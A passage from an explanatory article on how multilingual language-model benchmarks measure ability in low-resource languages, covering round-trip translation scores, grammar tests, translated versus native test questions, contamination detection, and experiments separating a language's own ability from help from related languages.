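The 0.94 correlation with user ratings comes from a simpler version of the test that used one language at a time. It covered Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, all high-resource languages. Nobody has shown that round-trip scores match what speakers of Quechua or Amharic think of a model.

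*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), by employees of the translation company RWS, scores each language separately. In the results published in August, 53 models each translated the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, and a panel of three models rated how much of the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder half of the sentences, the average over all models was 0.88 in German and 0.89 in Portuguese, but 0.31 in Guarani, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.29 in Fijian. Scores that low mean that a substantial part of the meaning was usually missing or wrong.

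These averages closely follow the amount of text online. Their correlation with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is 0.86. It is 0.84 among the 19 languages outside the Indo-European family, so the pattern does not depend on transfer between European languages. Maltese is the main exception. It has very little text on the web but scores about 0.74, which Burkert and colleagues attribute partly to the large amount of text that EU institutions translate into it as an official EU language. The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages is also narrowing. Between the oldest models, from 2024, and the newest, from mid-2026, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

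Round-trip translation has a long-known weakness in that a bad translation can come back as good English. A model could translate "It's raining cats and dogs" into Guarani word for word, translate it back the same way, and get full marks even though the Guarani sentence would puzzle a reader. Skorobogat and colleagues reply that modern models usually carry awkward wording through to the final English, where the judge can see it. That answers the objection for clumsy sentences but not for idioms translated word for word, which look normal once they are back in English.

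A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may have written poor Guarani, or it may have written good Guarani and then misread it. Human ratings correlated well with those of the M-GATE judges (0.78 on 300 examples), but like the judges, the human raters saw only the two English texts.

Reasoning also affects translation scores. In M-GATE, turning on a model's reasoning mode improved its translation score in all 27 comparisons. Skorobogat and colleagues found that reasoning helped mainly in low-resource languages and often lowered scores on informal text.

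### Testing grammar directly

A more direct way to test knowledge of a language is to see whether a model can tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) did this in 101 languages using MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word ending. In one English pair, the correct sentence begins "Many details remain" and the incorrect one "Many details remains". Random guessing would pick the correct sentence half the time.

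They measured each model's choice in four ways:

- They calculated the probability that the model gives to each sentence on its own. The model is right if the correct sentence is more probable.
- They did the same after a short cue in English, such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- They did the same after a cue in the test language, such as *Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch*.
- They asked the model in English which of the two sentences was grammatically correct.

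They tested six model families, each in two versions. The base version has only been through pre-training. The post-trained version has had further training to follow instructions and answer in the way users prefer, and it is the kind that people use in chatbots. These are the average accuracies for the largest model in each family, with every language counting equally:

| Method | Base | Post-trained |
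|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence alone | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Probability after an English cue | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Probability after a cue in the language | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Asking the model | 70.1 | 69.6 |

Asking models directly gives by far the lowest average score, but the effect varies between model families. The post-trained version of Llama 3 scored 57.3% when asked, barely better than guessing, but 79.2% when scored by probability. Gemma 4 did better when asked (82.3%) than by probability (76.1%). So a direct question partly measures how well a model handles that kind of question, and a low score does not prove that the model does not know the grammar.

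Post-training lowered accuracy in every group of languages. The groups here follow the amount of text in Common Crawl, and the scores use the probability of the sentence alone:

| Text online | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 7% |
| Large | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 9% |
| Medium | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 13% |
| Little or none | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 18% |

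The last column follows Chen and Jumelet's formula, applied here to the group averages. It divides the drop in accuracy by the base model's lead over guessing:

Share lost = (base − post-trained) / (base − 50)

In the languages with the least text, 2.8 / 15.3 gives 18%. The drop in points is smallest in that group, so the conclusion that low-resource languages lose the most depends on this formula. But a comparison of individual sentences supports that conclusion. For sentences on which the base model was equally confident, the odds that post-training would reverse a right answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in low-resource languages as in the languages with the most text.

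Some of the loss may come from how it was measured. Chen and Jumelet gave base models the plain sentence but gave post-trained models the same sentence formatted as a chat message, where a bare sentence with no request is unusual. Gemma 4, which lost the most, dropped from 85.6% to 76.1% when scored by probability but only from 84.4% to 82.3% when asked directly. Post-training seems to have left most of the model's knowledge of grammar intact, at least in a form it can use to answer questions.

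Cues in the test language helped low-resource languages most and made almost no difference in high-resource ones. This is the main evidence that ordinary tests understate low-resource ability. One possible explanation is that, without a cue, the model mistakes a short sentence in a small language for a misspelt sentence in a larger related language. Cues in English helped nearly as much on average, so the benefit may come largely from identifying the language.

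The improvement is small, though. For post-trained models, a cue in the language raised the overall average by 2.3 points, while the gap between the languages with the most and the least text is about 32 points. For 13 of the 36 languages with the least text, Chen and Jumelet had to use a substitute for the full cue. The 36 include extinct languages such as Gothic, and their test sets are small, so their average is only a rough guide to living low-resource languages. MultiBLiMP also tests only whether verbs and participles match their subjects, so it can't cover languages such as Thai, whose verbs never change form.

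M-GATE includes a much harder grammar test, which professional linguists wrote in each of 30 languages. Each language has 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences, and the model has to say whether each one contains a mistake. For most languages, the sentences depend on rules that English lacks. One Finnish sentence uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*, and three of the five models the linguists tried their sentences on accepted it.

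The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of incorrect sentences that the model flags, TN the number of correct ones it accepts, FP the number of correct ones it flags, and FN the number of incorrect ones it accepts. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives about 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36. A model that judged 34 of the 50 sentences of each kind correctly would get the same score, since (34 × 34 − 16 × 16) / 2,500 = 0.36. Most models scored near 0.

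These scores are low by design because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of the five trial models got wrong, then chose the hardest. On ordinary sentences, the same models score between 0.68 and 0.94, or about 84% to 97% correct. Burkert and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across languages. Most models did no better than chance in Japanese and Polish but beat it in Kinyarwanda, which has far less text online. The models are very unlikely to be better at Kinyarwanda than at Japanese, so the Japanese sentences were probably harder.

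M-GATE's grammar scores are still useful for comparing models in one language. Across models, the grammar scores have a correlation of only 0.56 with the round-trip scores, so a model that preserves meaning well when translating into a language and back may be poor at spotting mistakes in it.

### Translated questions and questions written in the language

Multilingual tests rely mostly on questions translated from English. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, the datasets that cover the most languages relied most on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest share of original material, thanks to projects devoted to African languages. Developers rarely report scores on these tests when they release a model.

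Translation can change a test in ways unrelated to the language. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In English, the two sentences often share words, and models rely heavily on this overlap. Translators usually handled the two sentences separately. If one sentence says that a man bought a car and the other that he owns a car, one Spanish version might use *coche* and the other *automóvil*, which removes the overlap that a model trained on English examples learned to use.

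Artetxe and colleagues raised the best results on XNLI, the inference test in XTREME, by allowing for the effects of translation. Scores rose by 2.8 points in the zero-shot setting and by 4.3 points for systems that first translate the test into English. At least some of the earlier errors therefore came from how the test was made. The models they used are now obsolete, but developers still build most multilingual tests by translation.

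Questions written in the language avoid these problems and can include local knowledge. *ADAGE*, published in July 2026, tests whether a model can pick the proverb that best fits a short modern story from four options. In one Japanese story, a teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints, and the answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." The researchers tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters and compared the results with an existing English proverb test.

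| Language | Options | Best score | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Japanese | 4 | 93.0 | 86.0 |
| Arabic | 4 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

According to the paper, models struggle on all three new tests, but the table supports this only for Arabic and Amharic. Nine of the 14 models scored higher in Japanese than in English. The paper also claims that translated tests overstate what models can do, but the study had no translated version of the proverb questions, so it can't show how much translation would have raised the scores.

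Several differences between the tests could explain part of the gap:

- The Japanese test has 100 questions from a list of 69 proverbs. The Arabic one has 1,222 questions from 822 proverbs, and the Amharic one 716 from 484.
- Some Japanese proverbs have close English or Chinese equivalents, such as "one stone, two birds". A model can recognise these from other languages, so even a question written in Japanese may partly test English.
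- A language model wrote the stories, and it may have written worse Amharic than Japanese. Three other models judged their quality and flagged 35% of the Amharic questions, 4% of the Arabic ones and 1% of the Japanese ones.

Removing the flagged questions changed the top five models' scores by at most 1.3 points. But the judges were weak in Amharic, and about 8% of the Amharic questions got no usable rating from any of the three.

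The pattern of wrong answers helps explain why Amharic scores were so low. Each question has two wrong options that resemble the right proverb in theme or meaning, and one that is random. In Arabic, models that answered wrongly chose the similar options more often than the random one, which suggests that they understood the story but chose the wrong proverb. In Amharic, the mistakes were split almost equally among the three options (33%, 35% and 32%), as if the models could barely read the text. In Bengali, by contrast, Skorobogat and colleagues found that models tested on INCLUDE mostly understood the question but lacked the fact. A low score can come from either problem, and researchers have to look at the mistakes to tell which.

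The difficulty of INCLUDE is also hard to compare across languages because its topics differ. Its German questions include some from driving tests, while the French ones cover other subjects. Scores from native speakers on the same questions would help show how hard each set is.

### Test questions in the training data

English can also raise a score through contamination, because a model may recognise a question in Swahili that it memorised in English. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on the English version of a test also scored higher on its translations.

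Outside researchers usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour. Uppadhyay and colleagues used two methods on seven recent models.

STAMP compares a model's results on the original questions with its results on nine reworded versions that mean the same. A model that does clearly better on the original wording has probably seen it before. The researchers flagged a model-language pair if the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05).

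The Data Contamination Quiz tests whether a model recognises the exact wording of a test question. GPT-4.1 writes four near-copies of the question by swapping some words for synonyms. The model has to pick the original from among them or answer "none of these". Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers first ran the quiz without the original, then put the original in the positions the model had chosen least.

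| Test | Models flagged in earlier work | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Originals recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 9 of 10 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths) | not tested | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (maths in African languages) | not tested | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | not tested | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | not tested | 1.0% | 18.8% |
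| FLORES (translation) | 7 of 7 | 1.2% | not tested |

The older tests show the clearest signs of contamination, and both methods rank PAWS-X and MGSM highest. The low rates for newer tests are harder to interpret. With a threshold of 0.05, STAMP should flag about 5% of pairs by chance even if no model had seen the test. A rate of 1% or 2% is therefore not evidence of contamination, though STAMP may not be sensitive enough to detect it.

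On FLORES, earlier studies that looked mainly for overlap in wording flagged all seven models they tested, while STAMP flagged almost none. Both findings could be true if models had seen the FLORES sentences but did not translate them any better as a result. This also matters for speech, because the FLEURS recordings use FLORES sentences.

Both methods are probably weakest in low-resource languages, where scores are most in doubt, because they rely on a language model to write the alternative versions and such models write worse in those languages. In the quiz, GPT-4.1 changed 48.1% of the wording of Global MMLU questions in English but only 5.8% of AfriMGSM questions in Amharic. The Amharic versions were so close to the originals that even a model that had memorised an original might not pick it out. On AfriMGSM, models recognised 45.7% of the English originals but only 15.3% of those in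 other languages, which is below chance. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that lower contamination in low-resource languages may only reflect a weaker detector.

STAMP would probably also miss a leak of the English version of the test. A model that had seen only the English question would have the same advantage on the original Amharic wording as on the rewritten versions, so STAMP would find no difference between them.

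The quiz is also flawed because the prompt names the test. When the researchers gave models the same 100 English maths problems under two different test names, recognition changed by one point for one model and by 23 points for another.

Developers could settle some of these questions by checking their own training data, but few publish such checks. Of the 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, only three reported any test for contamination, and none of the three looked for leaks from one language to another.

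## Experiments that separate a language's own ability from its relatives'

A model's score in Galician mixes what it learned from Galician with what it learned from Portuguese, Spanish and English. To separate them, an experiment needs controls, which are extra runs that each remove one source of help or hold it constant. Four controls would do most of the work for Galician:

1. **A nearest-relative baseline.** Take a system with no Galician training and set it to Portuguese. Whatever it gets right requires no knowledge specific to Galician.
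2. **A model trained on the target language alone.** Train a model from scratch on Galician data only. Its score then owes nothing to other languages.
3. **Related and unrelated helper languages.** Train one model on Galician plus 50 hours of Portuguese and another on Galician plus 50 hours of Turkish. If Portuguese helps more, the extra gain comes from relatedness, because both models got the same amount of data.
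4. **Test items that a relative cannot supply.** Include words such as *bágoa* ("tear"), which is *lágrima* in both Portuguese and Spanish.

Researchers have usually run only one or two of these at a time.

### One speech model per language

The September 2026 paper on *BuzzASR* comes closest to making this separation for speech. For the 19 FLEURS languages that Whisper does not support, the nearest-relative baseline is Whisper's score when set to a related language. The team then fine-tuned Whisper separately on each of the 102 languages, using about ten hours of FLEURS recordings and up to 90 hours from Common Voice where available.

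The team fine-tuned Whisper in two ways. Simple fine-tuning trains the model only on recordings and their transcripts. Full fine-tuning also replaces Whisper's list of word pieces with one built for the language, and uses up to 500,000 lines of ordinary text to train the part of the model that writes text. With three settings for each method, this took 612 training runs.

The better of the two recipes for each language beat the original Whisper in 77 of the 102 languages and roughly halved the median character error rate (CER). These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the team chose the better recipe by its score on the test set. Most of the languages with little or no gain were ones that Whisper already transcribed well, such as English and French. In a few languages, training raised the CER sharply, from 1.9% to 29.0% in Finnish and from 12.3% to 67.6% in Tamil. The team thinks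 this kind of training can be unstable and that more runs might fix it.

For the 19 unsupported languages, the paper's results make it possible to calculate how many of the baseline's errors the training removed:

Share removed = (baseline error − error after training) / baseline error

Whisper supports Spanish, a very close relative of Asturian. When set to Spanish, Whisper had a CER of 14.65% on Asturian, and training on Asturian cut this by 67%, to 4.89%. The nearest relatives of Irish that Whisper supports are Welsh and Breton, which Irish speakers cannot understand. Training cut the CER on Irish by 80%, from 77.11% to 15.70%.

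The table adds four more of the 19. The paper names the substitute language for only three of them, so the others are marked "not stated".

| Language | Whisper set to | Baseline CER | After training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | Spanish | 14.7 | 4.9 | 67% |
| Kyrgyz | Kazakh | 34.7 | 11.2 | 68% |
| Oriya | Bengali | 78.0 | 16.3 | 79% |
| Irish | not stated | 77.1 | 15.7 | 80% |
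| Wolof | not stated | 79.8 | 15.7 | 80% |
| Luo | not stated | 34.3 | 76.9 | none (errors more than doubled) |

Training reduced the error rate in 18 of the 19 languages, and the median share of errors removed was 70%. So for most of these languages, a relative cannot account for the final score. Asturian is the clearest exception, because most of its score was available without any Asturian training. The Spanish setting already got roughly 85 of every 100 characters right, and Asturian training added about ten more. Irish training removed a similar share of errors, but the baseline got only roughly 23 characters right and training added about 61.

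Oriya and Bengali have different scripts, so some of the baseline's 78% error rate may also come from Whisper writing Oriya speech in Bengali letters, much as the 2022 baseline was penalized for writing Urdu in the Hindi script. If so, the error rate understates how much Bengali helps with the sounds of Oriya, and part of the improvement from training in Oriya comes from learning its script.

A bad result after training, such as the one in Luo, does not prove that a language is hard to learn. On the same test, the largest version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR had a CER of 7.3% in Luo.

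### Whether a related helper does better than an unrelated one

*BuzzASR* also trained models on two languages at once. Five pairs were related: Catalan and Galician, Italian and Spanish, Polish and Russian, Russian and Ukrainian, and Tajik and Pashto. Five were unrelated, such as German and Swahili.

The two-language models were nearly always worse than models trained on one language. Their error rates were typically about 1.24 times as high for related pairs and 1.25 times as high for unrelated pairs, so relatedness made almost no difference. The only clear gain was for Cantonese, which improved by a factor of 1.38 when the model also trained on Georgian, an unrelated language.

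This seems to count against the view that scores mostly reflect closeness to other languages, but the test was weak. Whisper already supports every language in the ten pairs, so it had trained on a lot of Spanish before the pairing with Italian, and more data from a relative could add little. A useful experiment would compare how much Spanish and Turkish help with one of the 19 unsupported languages, such as Asturian. That test would still be imperfect, because Whisper would already have trained on a lot of Spanish.

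Every model in the project started from one that had learned its sounds and much of its vocabulary from other languages, so training on Asturian alone does not produce an Asturian-only model. With that start, a few dozen hours of the target language are enough to remove most errors, but the results cannot show how much of the learning depended on it.

A clean control would be a model trained only on the target language, but ten hours of speech are far too few to train a good recogniser from scratch. Training from scratch is easier with text. The *BuzzASR* paper notes that the Goldfish project trained small text models separately for 350 languages, and that even with less than a gigabyte of text, these could learn grammar about as well as much larger models. Wu and Dredze ran an earlier experiment of the same kind, training small BERT models with and without a related language.

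The team also tested how much the gains depend on the test data by training models for 17 languages on FLEURS alone. Compared with models trained on both FLEURS and Common Voice, these did better on FLEURS by a factor of 1.33 but worse on Common Voice by a factor of 1.15. So part of the improvement over Whisper comes from training on the same kind of recording as in the test. The effect is small next to the average improvement by a factor of 2.8, but Common Voice is read speech, like FLEURS, so the drop on phone calls could be much larger.

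### Galician and Georgian on the same test

The *BuzzASR* tables also contain a direct comparison of Galician with Georgian. These are character error rates on FLEURS and Common Voice together:

| System | Galician | Georgian |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| Whisper after simple fine-tuning | 1.5 | 72.7 |
| Whisper after full fine-tuning | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest model | 2.0 | 2.4 |

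Whisper does far worse on Georgian than on Galician, as the closeness view predicts. On Meta's model, the two languages have almost the same character error rate. The gap in word error rate is wider, at 7.3% for Galician and 11.8% for Georgian, partly because Georgian words are longer. Meta's model was probably trained on much more Georgian speech than Whisper was, and some of that speech may have come from these same collections. Still, the result shows that a language without a large relative can reach Galician's character error rate.

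Some of Georgian's trouble on Whisper comes from the word pieces the model uses to write text, which suit English. An average piece covers 3.5 characters of Galician but only 0.4 of Georgian, so the model needs more than two pieces on average to write one Georgian letter. Simple fine-tuning kept the original pieces and made Georgian much worse, while full fine-tuning replaced them and improved on the original model. Languages without large relatives often have their own script, so unless a comparison accounts for word pieces, their effect will look like the effect of lacking a relative.

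### The same small amount of data for every language

Differences in training data confound most comparisons between languages. XTREME-UP addresses this by limiting labelling to eight hours per language for each task. Ruder and colleagues converted this limit into a number of examples by estimating how long each one takes to label. Translating a sentence takes about four minutes, so each language gets 120 sentences. Marking the names in a sentence takes about 20 seconds, which allows about 1,400 sentences. Transcribing a scanned page takes 45 minutes, which allows nine pages.

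Researchers may use any amount of data from high-resource languages. For under-represented languages, they may add raw text, but using labelled data from a very similar task would go against the spirit of the benchmark. Ruder and colleagues also advise against ready-made translation systems, because these have usually trained on large amounts of translated text, which would break the eight-hour limit unnoticed. They ask anyone who changes the pre-training data to report how much of it overlaps with the test answers.

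They compared two models fine-tuned on these small sets, mT5 and ByT5, with a model about 100 times larger that got only five examples in its prompt. mT5 reads text as word pieces, while ByT5 reads it as bytes, the units computers use to store letters. chrF is a translation score from 0 to 100, like BLEU, but counts shared sequences of characters. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | mT5, fine-tuned | ByT5, fine-tuned | Flan-PaLM, five examples |
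|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 74.0 | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Answering questions | 59.7 | 71.4 | 22.9 |
| Turning requests into commands | 21.8 | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| Autocomplete | 12.7 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| Translation from English (chrF) | 22.5 | 26.9 | 32.1 |

The large model beat the two small models only on translation, probably because it had seen translated text in pre-training. Only 22% of its pre-training data was in languages other than English, compared with 94% for the small models. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the experimental design still works.

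The fine-tuned models in XTREME-S train on examples from every language together, so a good score in Zulu may come from the Zulu examples, from those in closely related Xhosa, or from English. Fine-tuning on each language alone would separate these sources, but it would require dozens of extra training runs per task.

The eight-hour limit also counts only labelling, not training workers, checking results or building tools. In speech recognition, the baselines only corrected transcripts from an existing recogniser, so their error rates do not show what eight hours of labelled speech can achieve.

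### Languages that the model has never met

Another way to remove prior knowledge is to test a language that is almost certainly missing from the training data. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues tested Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and no high-resource relative. They put a linguist's 500-page grammar into a language model's prompt and asked the model to translate. It could then translate short sentences to some extent, which suggested that it had learned from the grammar.

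Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested which part of the book helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's example sentences and words with their translations, its explanations of grammar, or both. They then scored 100 sentences in each direction with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences.

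| In the prompt | Length (thousands of word tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The book's example sentences, which make up less than a fifth of it, accounted for nearly all of its benefit. Using the whole book instead of only the examples raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues found that this gap matched the number of test words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations seem to have helped mainly because they also contain Kalamang words. A small translation model trained on the example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

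Gemini already had a little ability in Guarani, and giving it the whole grammar book made translation worse. The score into Guarani fell from 26.6 without the book to 22.2 with it.

So the Kalamang test measures how well a model can look up words and imitate examples. That ability is useful and cannot come from a related language. But the test is small, and no Kalamang speaker judged the translations. It also depends on a grammar book that took a linguist years to write, although Aycock and colleagues report that more than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary.

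Later work suggests models can use grammar rules when there are few enough of them. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) generated artificial languages with exact rules and gave models the rules. Some models translated fairly well when the grammar had a few hundred words, but results fell sharply as the vocabulary approached the several thousand words a real language would need. These artificial languages have no relatives or leaked data to help the models, but they also lack the idioms and exceptions of real languages.

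### Removing the relative with a cipher

Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Rashid*, found an easier way to make a language unfamiliar. They swapped the letters of ten well-resourced languages, including German, Hindi and Turkish, using a fixed key for each that replaced vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants. With a key that turns *n* into *k*, *o* into *a*, *i* into *u*, *t* into *b* and *e* into *i*, Galician *noite* ("night") would become *kaubi*. The grammar stays the same, but the words no longer resemble those of any relative. The researchers can then reverse the key and score the result with ordinary tools.

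Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could not translate the ciphered text and scored below 5 BLEU in every language. The researchers then gave the model a dictionary, three translated examples, information about word forms and a short description of the grammar. This improved translation into English, but most of the output was still unusable. Only 11.9% of the translations into English, and 1% of those into the ciphered language, scored above the minimum from an automatic judge that counts errors.

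The cipher also lets researchers add a related language back in a controlled way. To translate English into ciphered Hindi, for example, Bafna and colleagues first had a system translate the English into ordinary Marathi, then had GPT-5.1 translate the Marathi into ciphered Hindi. Human judges preferred the word order of these translations in all three languages they compared, though overall quality scores rose only slightly. Since the ciphered words look nothing like the Marathi ones, the gain must come from similar grammar and phrasing.

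Bafna and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. Real low-resource languages share words with their relatives, and a cipher removes all of that help. It also breaks patterns such as vowel harmony, where the vowels in a word must match. Ciphered Hindi keeps the structure of Hindi, so the results may not hold for languages whose grammar is unlike that of any large language. As a next step, Bafna and colleagues suggest a partial cipher, which would let researchers vary how close the relative is by leaving some shared words in place.

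### Training on relatives and testing on strangers

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) compared related and unrelated test languages in one experiment. They trained small language models to translate with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the prompt. The training languages included four varieties of Romansh, a Romance language of Switzerland. The team then tested the models on those four, two other Romansh varieties left out of training, and five unrelated languages: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin (also called Jinghpaw).

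They used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct translation. In reinforcement learning, it writes several translations and learns to favour those with higher chrF scores. These are the chrF scores for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, rescaled to 0 to 100:

| | Romansh varieties in training | Romansh varieties left out | Five unrelated languages |
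|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 32 | 18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 55 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 48 | 27 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the gain on the left-out Romansh varieties was 87% of the gain on the varieties in training, but scores in the unrelated languages halved. A benchmark of only Romansh varieties would have shown a large improvement in "unseen" languages, even though the model had only learned Romansh. Reinforcement learning helped less with Romansh than supervised fine-tuning did, but more with the unrelated languages, apparently because the model learned to use the material in its prompt.

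The comparison between the groups is not quite fair, because the models translated from Romansh into German but from English into the unrelated languages, which is harder. Translation direction cannot explain why scores on the unrelated languages fell after supervised training, since it was the same before and after. The base model's pre-training data may also have included some Wolof or Guarani, so only Kalamang is likely to have been new to the model.

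### Words in thousands of languages

All these experiments cover at most about a hundred languages. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, cover 2,746 by testing something much simpler, whether a model knows individual words. Their material comes mostly from existing dictionaries, which makes the test cheap to extend. It has four tasks, each of which runs in both directions, to and from English:

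| Task | Languages |
|---|---|
| Translate a single word | 2,746 |
| Translate a word shown in a sentence | 525 |
| Predict the next word of a translated sentence | 211 |
| Translate a sentence, scored word by word without regard to order | 211 |

A language's score is the average over its words, so common words do not count more than rare ones. For single words, an answer is marked correct if it matches any translation in the dictionary, with some allowance for different endings and, in English, for synonyms.

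Chang and Bafna tested six open models from 2023 and 2024. The models scored higher on understanding words than on producing them, which fits the difference between translating Aranese and writing Occitan. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in a language. They were very low for most low-resource languages, climbed steeply for mid-resource languages and levelled off for high-resource ones. Indo-European was the family with the highest average. But the best predictors of a score were the direction of translation, whether the model officially supported the language, and the language's resource level, all ahead of family.

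The paper proposes the single-word task as a substitute where no translated sentences exist. Across languages that have both kinds of test data, its scores correlated with BLEU at 0.87 for translation into English and 0.77 for translation out of it. Those languages are better documented than the other 2,500 or so, for which nobody has checked whether the relationship holds. The dictionaries are also noisy, and some have only a few hundred entries. In one example from the paper, the expected Basque translation of "win" is *aurrea hartu*, which means something closer to "get ahead". A model that gave the usual word, *irabazi*, would be marked wrong if the dictionary did not list it.

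In that example, the model answered *ganar*, which is Spanish. Basque is unrelated to Spanish, so the test correctly gave the answer no credit. When a language does have a large relative, the test often gives credit for answers that come from knowing the relative. Another example asks for a translation of the Occitan sentence *Los trabalhadors devon sovent obtenir l'aprobacion de sos superiors* ("Workers must often get their superiors' approval"). The model gets credit for seven of the nine words, and a reader who knows French could do about as well without having studied Occitan.

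The dictionaries could solve this problem too, because they cover the large languages. Researchers could drop every Galician word that resembles its Portuguese or Spanish equivalent and score the model on the remaining words, such as *bágoa*. This would shorten the Galician test considerably but barely change the Georgian one.
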